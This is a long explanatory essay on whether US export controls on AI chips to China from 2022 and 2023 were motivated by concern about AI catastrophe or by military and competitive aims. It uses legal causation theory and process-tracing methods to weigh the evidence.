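# Whether US AI chip export controls owed anything to AI risk concern

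## The two rules and the question about their origin

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors used to build systems such as ChatGPT, and of much of the machinery for making them. The restrictions are based on two Commerce Department rules, the first released on 7 October 2022 and a wider one on 17 October 2023. The government gave military and security reasons for both, and many commentators have read them as moves in a contest with China. A few critics have argued that the rules had another motive, the worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe whichever country built it. At the time, that worry was common mainly in a fairly small circle of researchers, donors and policy analysts.

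### How an export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Weapons have their own rules, while the chip rules belong to a separate system for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Congress gave the president authority over these items in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed regulations. Whether an item on BIS's Commerce Control List needs permission depends on the reason for the control and on the destination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

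The permission is called a licence, and most trade with China did not need one before the chip rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022), American companies exported $124.6 billion of goods to China in 2020. About $22.6 billion of that was dual-use technology on the control list, and BIS required licences for only $478 million of this technology, or 2.1 per cent.

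A licence requirement does not formally ban exports. Its effect depends largely on the standard officials use to review applications. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to, and under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers regard a presumption of denial as "effectively barring" exports. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the October 2022 chip control as a legal licence requirement that was in fact a ban. The government can therefore loosen or tighten a control without changing the list of controlled items. In January 2026, for example, BIS moved one class of Nvidia and AMD chips from presumption of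 denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, so sellers still needed a licence but now had some prospect of getting one.

Two further tools extend the system's reach. The first is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies, institutes and people whose activities it considers contrary to American security or foreign policy interests. Anyone exporting to a listed party typically needs a licence, even for items that could otherwise be exported to that country without one. The best-known entry is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

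The second tool, the foreign direct product rule, can extend American export law to goods that never pass through the United States, if a factory abroad makes them with certain American technology, software or equipment. After BIS used the rule against Huawei in 2020, a chipmaker such as TSMC in Taiwan needed an American licence to supply Huawei with chips from a production line that relied on American tools. The rule reaches very widely for advanced chips, because practically every production line in the world relies on some American tools. *The United States Announces Export Controls*, a survey in the *American Journal of International Law*, points out that all high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the United States.

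Suppose that in November 2022 a cloud computing company in Shanghai wants to buy a thousand A100 processors from Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market for AI chips. Nvidia designs the A100 in California, and a contractor in Taiwan makes it. The chip's performance puts it under a new entry in the Commerce Control List that requires a licence for exports to China, so Nvidia applies to BIS, stating who will receive the chips and for what purpose. BIS chairs a review process that also includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and the officials start from a presumption of denial, even for a civilian use such as rendering films. The licence requirement still applies if the chips ship straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, because the foreign direct product rule covers them there too. If the company had placed its order in July 2022, Nvidia would ordinarily have needed no licence.

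### What an AI chip does

Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for video games. An ordinary processor works through a few complicated tasks very quickly, while a GPU does thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Training an AI model consists almost entirely of such calculations. A computer runs text or images through the model, measures how wrong the output is, slightly adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model, and repeats this an enormous number of times. People in the field call the processing power this uses "compute".

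Developers train large language models on thousands of chips because a single chip would take too long. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second, roughly the speed at which the October 2022 controls began to apply, would need about 32 years to do that. A thousand such chips could in theory finish in twelve days, but in practice they would take a good deal longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Developers have since trained models that needed many times more compute than GPT-3.

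Memory is the other constraint. GPT-3's 175 billion numbers take up about 350 gigabytes in the usual format, and an A100 chip holds at most 80. Developers therefore have to spread a model over many chips, which constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between chips matters almost as much as the speed of the chips.

Very few companies can supply hardware of this kind. CSIS cites a brokerage's estimate that Nvidia accounted for 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China in 2022. That concentration makes chips an unusually convenient target for a government that wants to limit another country's AI development. Chips are also easier to restrict than software or research papers, which can cross borders in seconds, because they have to be made in a factory.

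### The two rules

The October 2022 interim final rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) required licences to send China the most advanced chips, computers containing them, items for Chinese supercomputers, and certain chipmaking equipment. It also restricted American help with advanced chip production in China and tightened the limits on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Most applications faced a presumption of denial, but those for chipmaking items bound for plants in China owned by American or allied companies were reviewed case by case.

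An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS received 43 comments on this rule, and in October 2023 it responded to them and revised the controls at the same time.

The October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), changed the technical tests for which chips need a licence, so that sellers could no longer avoid the requirement by slightly altering their products. It extended the controls beyond China to the other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they buy. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a companion rule made similar changes to the controls on chipmaking equipment, and on the same day BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in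 all, to the Entity List.

BIS has amended the controls repeatedly since then. In November 2026 it added a licence requirement aimed at data centres outside China that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The order of events

The first restrictions came in letters to individual companies, some weeks before the first rule. BIS can tell a firm by letter that a particular product now needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public notice. Lawyers call these "is informed" letters. The public learned of the 2022 letters because Nvidia and AMD, another American chip designer, disclosed them. At a public briefing that October, Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler would not confirm that the letters existed (Kendler 2022, *Written Presentation of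 Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*).

- 26 August 2022: the government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia, according to the company filing that WorldECR, in *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*, quotes. AMD receives a similar order about its top AI chip. The news breaks on 31 August, and Nvidia warns that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, as McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, reported.
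- 7 October 2022: BIS releases the first rule. It turns the content of the letters into general law, as the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers*, explained to clients.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
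- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it.
- 17 October 2023: BIS releases the second rule, most of which takes effect on 17 November.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI. Among much else, it requires developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government.

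Concern about AI risk was therefore much more widespread when the second rule came out than when the first did. In October 2022, few people outside the field had used a large language model, and few in Washington talked about AI as a threat to humanity. If concern about AI risk affected the first rule, it must have come from people who held it before the public took notice. By October 2023, the industry's own chief executives had signed a statement of that concern, and the White House was thirteen days from issuing an executive order on the safety of AI models. That makes influence on the second rule easier to imagine, although BIS was revising a control whose basic design it had settled the year before.

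### The dispute

Critics who see such an influence usually trace it to two overlapping schools of thought. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Longtermism is the view that protecting the interests of people in the distant future is a key moral priority. Many people in both camps count an AI catastrophe among the worst things that could happen to humanity, though neither school is specifically about AI or China. Donors from these circles were funding AI policy research in Washington well before ChatGPT was released.

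In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Jacob Davis argued from public documents that longtermists were "key players" in the October 2022 decision. His second Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), says the controls showed every sign of careful direction by a think tank with effective altruist funding. The longtermists Davis describes especially fear advanced AI in the hands of authoritarian governments, so even in his account, worry about AI is hard to separate from rivalry with China. The more common account explains the controls without longtermists. It starts from the reasons BIS gave, which concern China's weapons, armed forces and surveillance, and from military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian and military sectors. If any chip that a Chinese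 company buys may end up with the army, the argument goes, a government determined to keep such chips from the army has to block their sale to everyone in China, whatever its officials believe about the long-run dangers of AI. Both sides can accept that people worried about AI catastrophe worked on chip policy and that Washington wanted an advantage over Beijing. They disagree over whether the rules would have been any different without the people worried about catastrophe.

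## What would count as owing something to AI risk concern

Settling that dispute requires deciding which worries count as AI risk concern and what kind of effect they must have had on the rules. An official can have several fears about AI at once, and those fears do not all lead to the same export rule.

### Four fears and a forecast

AI risk concern, strictly defined, consists of two fears, and both would remain if China had no AI industry. The fear of losing control is that an AI system will pursue aims its makers never intended and that nobody will be able to stop it. A system from California would be as dangerous in this way as one from Beijing, unless one developer were more careful than the other. The fear of catastrophic misuse is that somebody will use AI to kill on a huge scale, for instance by designing a pathogen. The attacker could be anyone with access to a capable model, so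 it matters little which country built the model.

Fear of China's army using AI is different from AI risk concern. A defence official can worry about software that picks targets or helps design missiles without expecting AI ever to become much more capable than it is today. Such an official fears China's army and would not be alarmed if Britain had the same chips.

Another fear is that an authoritarian government will hold the most powerful AI and use it to control its own population or dominate other countries. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." His January 2026 essay, as summarised in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), warned of misuse, such as biological attacks that could kill millions, and separately of China's government, which already runs a high-tech surveillance state.

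Belief in compute, the forecast that more processing power will reliably yield more capable AI, often accompanies these fears but does not commit anyone to a goal. *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas* (Jacobs 2013), a guide to testing whether ideas shaped a policy, separates people's goals from their beliefs about what causes what, and belief in compute is the second kind. Amodei makes a forecast of this general kind in the same essay, in a passage about the "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" that Lockwood quotes on a personal website. An investor in Nvidia could believe the same thing and welcome it. The CSIS report on the October 2022 rule concluded that the Biden administration believed the hype about AI's transformative potential. Even if that was right, a general planning for a war over Taiwan could have drawn the same conclusion about chips as a researcher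 worried about extinction.

Officials may still have learned the forecast from people who had studied compute because they feared a catastrophe. In that case, the rule would owe something to those people's work, even if the officials did not share their fear.

### Why the authoritarian fear is a border case

The fear that an authoritarian state will lead in AI is hard to classify as either AI risk concern or national rivalry. Some people hold it because they expect AI to become so powerful that a government could use it to stay in power forever, which they regard as a catastrophe comparable to the others. Yet they support nearly the same measures as people who simply want the United States to win. Euronews (2026) reported Amodei's conclusion that democracies should not sell advanced chips to authoritarian states, China in particular, and that blocking chips and chipmaking tools was "perhaps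 the most important single action we can take". In another essay, Amodei lists chip export controls and transparency laws among the policies that safety advocates have pressed for. These statements came years later and cannot prove what motivated the rules in 2022, but they show that one person can support chip controls as both AI safety policy and China policy.

One way to sort such people is to ask whether they would fear the same power in other hands. Amodei does, since according to Euronews the essay also names democracies and AI companies as potential misusers. Someone who would be content for Washington to have that power has a China-competition motive, however they describe it. But few officials have said enough in public to be sorted this way, so a verdict on the rules needs a strict version that excludes fear of authoritarian AI and a broad version that includes it. Davis's articles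 in Jacobin are much easier to defend on the broad version, because it counts the longtermists' fear of authoritarian AI.

AI risk concern also does not reliably lead to support for export controls. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes seriously the possibility that AI kills everyone and agrees with Amodei about the controls, but doubts that an "aggressively adversarial framing" will end well. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead argues that if the technology is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers becomes "suicidally reckless" and only international cooperation will do. So evidence that an adviser feared an AI catastrophe does not show that the adviser wanted to keep chips from China.

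### What "owe" can mean

In the plainest sense, the rules owe something to AI risk concern if they would not have existed without it. Lawyers call this the "but for" test and use it to decide whether a victim would have come to the same harm but for the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law.

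AI risk concern could also have had a smaller influence on the controls. Without it, the rules might have come later, or covered different chips, countries or users. The legal text might have given different reasons, or officials might have talked about the rules differently in public. Any of these can change without the others. For example, an official who widened a rule out of fear of extinction, but mentioned only missiles in the preamble, would have changed the rule's scope but not its stated justification. A change in public rhetoric is the easiest of these to make, because no company loses a sale.

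The answer to a "but for" question can depend on which imaginary world one uses to test it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defendant who negligently destroys a life preserver, after which a sailor drowns for want of one. Whether the sailor would have drowned but for the negligence depends on whether one imagines the life preserver hanging in its place or lost to heavy seas anyway. The same problem arises in imagining Washington in 2022 without AI risk concern. The analysts it drew into chip policy might have worked on something else, or might have studied chips on a defence grant. Probably the fairest assumption is that the concern and the money it attracted disappear, while China's military-civil fusion policy and Nvidia's hold on the market stay as they were.

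### When either cause would have been enough

The "but for" test counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, so it fails when two causes were each enough to produce the outcome. If two people start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough, the test implies that neither fire was a cause. Philosophers call this situation overdetermination, and courts do not accept the test's result. The same problem would arise with chip controls. If worry about Chinese weapons was enough to produce the October 2022 rule, the test implies that the rule owed nothing to AI risk concern, however strong that concern was. But if AI risk concern was also enough by itself, the test implies that the rule owed nothing to the military motive either, which is absurd.

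Legal theorists address this problem by counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient, even when another sufficient set was present. Each fire passes this test, and AI risk concern could pass it without having been enough alone. Suppose one group of officials was worried about weapons, another about economic rivalry and a third about AI catastrophe, and any two of the groups could have secured the decision. No single group was necessary for the decision, but each was a necessary part of a pair that was sufficient.

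The military motive may have been sufficient on its own, with AI risk concern adding only some encouragement. That would be like a shallow stab wound inflicted at the same moment as a fatal one. Most people's intuition is that the shallow wound contributed to the death, but courts have been inconsistent about holding the person who inflicted it liable. For October 2022, this seems more realistic than two equal fires. To be an equal fire, AI risk concern would have had to be strong enough on its own to make a government give up its companies' chip sales to China, at a time when few people in Washington shared it.

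Concern about AI risk could have caused the chip rules even if similar rules would have come later without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* gives an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so she caused the break, even though Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Similarly, if people worried about catastrophe got a rule through in October 2022, their concern caused that rule, even if military planners would have obtained one in 2024 anyway. But military planners may have been the ones who got the 2022 rule through, with the people worried about catastrophe on course to obtain one later, and in that case the concern didn't cause it.

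So it helps to ask whether the rule would have existed on the same date and in the same form without AI risk concern. Applied too strictly, though, this test would count almost any influence as a cause, even a lawyer moving a comma in the October 2022 rule. A sensible minimum is that the concern changed someone's ability to buy or sell chips, by adding a chip to the list or removing one, changing which countries the rule covered, or moving the date by months.

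Often nobody could show even that much about a single adviser. The philosopher David Lewis allowed for causes that only raise the chance of an effect. If a dial sets how likely a bomb is to explode, a person who turns it up helps cause the explosion that follows, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway. An adviser who made a chip rule much more likely would likewise count as a cause of it.

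### Three hard cases

An official might privately fear that AI will end humanity but mention only Chinese missiles in every meeting and memo. The rule's justification and the public rhetoric would then owe nothing to that fear. The rule's scope or date might, if the fear was why the official insisted on a lower chip threshold or refused to let the matter drop. Jacobs suggests looking at how people behave on issues where their convenient argument is not available. An official who also presses for safety tests on American models, which the missile argument does not support, is probably moved by AI risk. However, superiors tend to appoint people who agree with them, so an official's convictions usually match their instructions. If the superiors already wanted this rule for military reasons, the private fear may have added very little.

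A China hawk who has never worried about human extinction may start talking about "frontier models" because people who work on AI safety use the phrase and it sounds up to date. So far, only public rhetoric owes them something. Jacobs warns about this habit of picking whichever circulating ideas suit a policy already chosen for other reasons. But if the people drafting a rule later turned "frontier model" into a legal category with a compute threshold, the rule would cover different things. Its scope would then owe something to whoever devised the category, even though the hawk shared none of their fears.

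The case of the researcher is harder, and it is close to what Davis alleges. A donor worried about AI catastrophe funds a think tank, a researcher there writes a paper about keeping chips from the Chinese army that never mentions extinction, and BIS acts on it. Lewis held that causation passes along a chain like this one. The philosopher Douglas Ehring offered a counterexample. Someone puts potassium salts in a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. Each step caused the next, but it seems wrong to say that the salts caused the ignition, since a yellow flame would also have ignited the object.

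It therefore matters whether the donor's funding affected the rule. If nobody else would have paid for the paper, and BIS would have written a different rule without it, the rule's scope owes something to the donor's concern about AI risk, even if neither the researcher nor the official shared it. If the researcher would have written the same paper in the same month on a defence grant, the donor changed only who paid for it. In both cases, a military argument persuaded BIS.

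### How to weigh the evidence

Political scientists usually use process tracing to test whether an idea shaped a decision. They follow the decision step by step and ask which explanation each piece of evidence favours. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts the evidence by how much it can prove.

An explanation has to pass a "hoop" test to survive. One such test for AI risk concern is whether anyone who held it, inside or outside the government, could influence the officials drafting the rule before October 2022. Passing would prove little, because plenty of other people could influence them too. A "smoking gun" would be a memo from that summer that proposed a particular clause because of the danger of AI catastrophe, followed by the same clause in the rule. The lack of such a memo would not refute the explanation. Weaker evidence, such as an official's former employer, is a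 "straw in the wind", although several straws together can add up to meaningful evidence. Mahoney, another political scientist, points out that the stronger tests also become straws in the wind when the facts behind them are in doubt. In a note added in 2019, Collier stresses that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. Proof that BIS feared Chinese weapons therefore does not rule out that some officials there also feared AI.

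How much a topic's absence from the record shows depends partly on how complete the record is. Jacobs studied the German officials who designed the world's first public pension scheme in 1889, and found no sign that they had discussed whether a later government might raid the fund. Within 30 years the money was gone. Their silence is good evidence that they overlooked this risk, because the transcripts are fairly complete and some of those present would have gained by raising it. BIS has published no such transcripts of its discussions in 2022, so the absence of AI catastrophe from its public statements is much weaker evidence that officials didn't consider it.

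People's statements about their own influence are also unreliable. Bennett and Checkel, in *Process Tracing*, advise discounting statements that serve the speaker and giving more weight to those that do not, as when the billionaire Warren Buffett calls for higher taxes on the wealthy. An official who cites Chinese weapons is choosing the reason Congress is least likely to object to. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, found that lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, while their rivals may exaggerate it to stir up a backlash. AI risk donors and their critics have much the same incentives.

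Dür also argues that process tracing tends to understate influence, because some links in the causal chain usually leave no evidence, while comparing what a group wanted with what it got tends to overstate influence, because the match may be a coincidence. Using both methods corrects some of the error, so it helps to ask both who spoke to whom and what each motive would have put into the rules.

Jacobs illustrates this with President George W. Bush's tax cuts of 2001. The administration sold them partly as a quick stimulus, but most of the money came late and went to wealthy people, who were the least likely to spend it. Provisions that burden the government or its supporters are especially revealing. For the chip controls, the clearest evidence of AI risk concern would be a clause that burdened American companies for the sake of safety and did nothing to hold China back.

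The predictions in the table follow from the motives themselves, and some separate the motives better than others. Safety conditions on licences would be strong evidence of AI risk concern, because no other motive gives a reason for them. Controls on chipmaking equipment fit the military and competition motives best, but a person worried about AI risk might want them too. BIS's export powers do not cover a model that an American company trains in the United States for American customers, so the absence of domestic limits from an export rule is not evidence either way. One has to look instead at what the rest of the government was doing. A real rule may also be a compromise between people with different motives. The authoritarian fear and the China-competition motive lead to the same prediction in almost every row, so the contents of the rules rarely distinguish them.

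| Feature of the policy | AI risk concern (loss of control and misuse) | Fear of an authoritarian lead | Military and China-competition motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits at home | Safety tests or reporting duties for American developers too | Little beyond protection against theft | None, since they would slow American companies |
| Countries covered | All, or all that lack safety rules | Authoritarian states, above all China | China, and countries likely to pass chips on to it |
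| Cloud access (renting chips remotely) | Checks on anyone who trains a very large model | A bar on customers from authoritarian states | A bar on Chinese customers |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Limits on sharing dangerous models with anyone, including by free publication | Limits on transfers to authoritarian states | Limits on transfers to China |
| Conditions on licences | Safety tests, secure storage, reports of accidents | Promises not to use the chips for repression | Promises not to resell the chips or supply the army |
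| Chipmaking equipment | Possible, to keep the world's supply of compute small and easy to monitor | Strict controls on China | Strict controls on China |
| Exemptions for allies | Only for allies with safety rules of their own | Yes, for democracies | Yes, for allies that enforce the controls |

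## Whether military and China-competition motives were enough to produce the 2022 rule

The argument that the October 2022 rule can be explained without AI risk concern has four premises. American officials believed that China's army and weapons laboratories used American chips. Attempts to cut off those users by name had failed, because a civilian company or university in China could buy chips and pass them on. The US government had also learned from earlier disputes that chips gave it power over Chinese companies. And by September 2022 the White House had decided that a lead of a few years was no longer enough. A government that believed all this had reason to block sales of the best American chips to anyone in China, even if none of its officials had worried about AI escaping human control.

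### American technology in Chinese weapons research

In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, and three national supercomputing centres to the Entity List. According to the bureau's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the university had built two supercomputers with American processors, and officials believed China was using both in "nuclear explosive activities". Weapons designers want such machines to simulate explosions instead of setting them off.

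Further listings followed under the next two presidents. In June 2019 BIS added the supercomputer maker Sugon, which had publicly acknowledged military customers, along with three related chip companies and a Chinese army computing institute. In April 2021 it added four more supercomputing centres and three chip designers. BIS said it listed them because they had bought American items for work that supported China's army or its weapons of mass destruction (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2021). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said supercomputers were vital for developing "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons" (Department of Commerce, *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List*, 2021).

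One of the three designers was Phytium, based in Tianjin. The day before its listing took effect, The Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (2021) described a military research centre in southwest China where a supercomputer running on Phytium chips simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Iain Boyd, an aerospace researcher, told the Post that engineers have to analyse hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag, and that without supercomputers this "could take a decade". According to the full story, which the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) republished, the centre's scientists had published papers about calculations on Phytium chips, but the papers didn't discuss weapons.

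Phytium designed its own chips, so a ban on selling it American ones would not have stopped it. But it used American design software, and TSMC made the chips in Taiwan on production lines that contained American machinery. Analysts told the Post that China would find ways around the listings unless Washington also restricted access to foreign factories that used American tools. Eighteen months later, the October 2022 rule imposed that restriction for advanced chips. So in 2021, people who said they were worried about missiles were already advocating at least one of the rule's main features.

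All of this concerns simulation rather than AI. The main public evidence about AI chips came in 2022 from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University funded in part by donors worried about AI risk. Its paper *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for a total of 97 identifiable AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, including Nvidia and Intel. It found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei.

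Ninety-seven chips is very few compared with the thousands that developers use to train large models. The true number was probably higher. Only 11 of the contracts gave a quantity, and the researchers could not see almost 2,000 classified contracts that the army awarded between March and December 2020, according to Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*. The records also do not show whether the chips arrived. They are good evidence that the army wanted American AI chips in 2020, but weak evidence that it depended on them.

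A sceptic can also point out that China's weapons laboratories had alternatives to American chips. By March 2021 China had two supercomputers capable of a million trillion calculations a second, both using Chinese-designed chips, according to *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*. But Chen's *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons* reported that a researcher on a Chinese hypersonic project complained that its supercomputer had a tenth of the speed of its American counterpart. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly argued that the Chinese army does not want his company's products, but Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* disputes this. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) examined more than 3,800 procurement records. Military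 units and academies asked for specific models of advanced chips and computing equipment 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 or its close relative, the A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Again, the records do not show whether the equipment was delivered.

The argument about motive depends on what officials believed in 2022, whether or not they were right, and evidence from 2026 cannot have persuaded them. Three rounds of listings under three presidents leave little doubt about what officials believed about supercomputers, but there is much less evidence of what they believed about AI chips.

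### Why naming the buyers failed

The 2015 listing stopped American companies from selling directly to the defence university, but the university obtained Intel's Xeon processors through shell companies and used them to build new world-class supercomputers, according to CSIS. In 2019 BIS reported that the university had also been buying goods as "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that were not on the list, which allowed it to get around the export control. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) added the name and the addresses.

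Customers' promises were no more reliable. Phytium had signed an agreement that its chips were not for military use, according to the finance chief of Alchip, the Taiwanese company that handled the last stage of the chips' design. CSET identified seven companies that supplied AI chips to the Chinese army, none of which was on an American control list, and compared a crackdown on the suppliers to "whack-a-mole". It concluded that probably none of the 97 chips had needed an export licence from any government. The army also bought ready-made AI systems from universities and private companies, which bought American chips for their own purposes.

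Even so, a government can accept all of this without banning sales to a whole country. CSET considered an embargo on AI chips and advised against it, because it would alienate allies and endanger the American chip industry. It proposed controls based on a chip's technical features, in cooperation with Taiwan, South Korea and other partners. In October 2022 BIS adopted part of that idea, defining the controlled chips by their performance, but it refused them to practically every buyer in China and acted before the allies had agreed to do the same. The military motive alone doesn't explain why officials chose the harsher course.

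Controls on a whole country leak too. By June 2023 China's top nuclear weapons laboratory was among the blacklisted organisations reportedly getting restricted chips through smuggling and cloud rental, according to CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023). C4ADS (2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026. But a leaky control on the whole country can still work better than a leaky control on a few organisations. A front company that could order chips openly under the old system, leaving officials to work out who was behind it, had to smuggle them under the new one. In 2022 officials had seven years' experience of leaks under the old system and none of leaks under the new one.

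### Chips as a lever before 2022

The Commerce Department discovered how much power it had in April 2018, when it banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm, for seven years. ZTE had violated a settlement over its trade with Iran and North Korea and lied about it. The company relied on American chips, and within weeks of the ban its main operations had "ceased", according to BloombergQuint's *How ZTE Ended Up in Middle of U.S.-China Trade War* (2018). President Trump intervened, and ZTE agreed to pay $1.4 billion to get back in business. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," said Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, in Bloomberg's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

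Huawei was harder to stop because even after BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019, partly over alleged breaches of Iran sanctions, it kept designing chips with American software and having them made abroad. The Department of Commerce responded in 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule, which it announced in *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. CSIS judged that the extension devastated Huawei's chip design business and forced it out of the market for several years.

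In these cases, the government was punishing companies or closing loopholes. With SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, it aimed to limit what a company could make in the future. When BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, the Department of Commerce cited military-civil fusion and SMIC's links to China's military industry. BIS would presumptively deny license applications for items uniquely needed to make chips at "10 nanometers or below", a label for the most advanced generations at the time. SMIC was then making mostly older chips. A Commerce official called the policy a "forward-looking technology redline", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020).

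American officials pursued the same aim in a long campaign in the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, and in 2018 it had a Dutch licence to send its most advanced model, worth $150 million, to a Chinese customer. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) reports that American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. They could have blocked it if American parts made up more than a quarter of the machine's value, but an audit found that the parts fell short of that threshold. So the officials held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the prime minister, and in July 2019 the White House gave the prime minister an intelligence report on what China could do with the technology. ASML's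 licence had expired a few weeks earlier, and the Dutch government did not renew it, so the machine was not shipped.

This history proves that Washington had the means to impose the rule, but not that it had a motive. The ZTE and Huawei cases began with the enforcement of sanctions on Iran, which would not explain a ban on AI chips. The SMIC and ASML cases are closer precedents, because officials were trying to keep China from making advanced chips at all, and they cited security and the Chinese army as reasons. They had adopted that aim by 2020, under a different president from the one who approved the October 2022 rule. But they had not yet extended the restrictions to every buyer in China or to finished AI chips.

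### "As large of a lead as possible"

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the clearest public statement of the administration's thinking before the rule (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in certain key technologies, but that this no longer suited the strategic environment. He argued that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced chips because so much else depended on them.

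Sullivan did not mention AI safety, accidents or loss of human control in the speech. He named AI among the computing technologies that were producing scientific discoveries, economic growth and "advanced military modernization efforts". He talked about a possible national research resource that would make AI computing available to any researcher in the United States, so he was not trying to slow the technology down at home. He came closest to AI risk when he worried that competitors would use American technology "against us or their own people". That is a fear of authoritarian power, which counts as AI risk concern only in the broad sense.

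Sullivan's speech is weaker evidence than it looks. The government had sent its letters to Nvidia and AMD three weeks earlier, so he was describing a policy already under way and may have shaped his doctrine to fit it. He was speaking at a conference on technology competition, where few people would have expected a warning about extinction. Someone who feared an AI catastrophe under Chinese rule would also want the largest possible lead.

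Still, Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology on the National Security Council, took the same position two weeks after the speech, saying in Brookings Institution's *Global China* (2022) that the United States had to "try to extend absolute advantage". Neither man needed to be concerned about AI risk to reach that conclusion, since a general reason to keep China behind in chips was enough.

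### Was it really about the chip industry?

Some critics of American controls see them as economic weapons. When BIS listed Phytium, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of protecting its "technological monopoly and hegemony". Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act two months before the October 2022 rule. The act set aside about $52 billion for the American chip industry, and companies that took the money had to accept limits on expanding in China. Officials who were spending that much on American factories probably also cared how Chinese factories fared.

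The Bureau of Industry and Security described the purpose of the controls as "focused national security policy objectives". It had reason to say this whatever its motive, since world trade rules allow export restrictions for security much more readily than for commercial advantage. The effect on Nvidia's sales is better evidence. A government that only wanted to help Nvidia would have let it keep selling, but the company stood to lose sales from the letters alone. Critics at the time warned that the money would go to Chinese chip designers, who had previously struggled to win customers.

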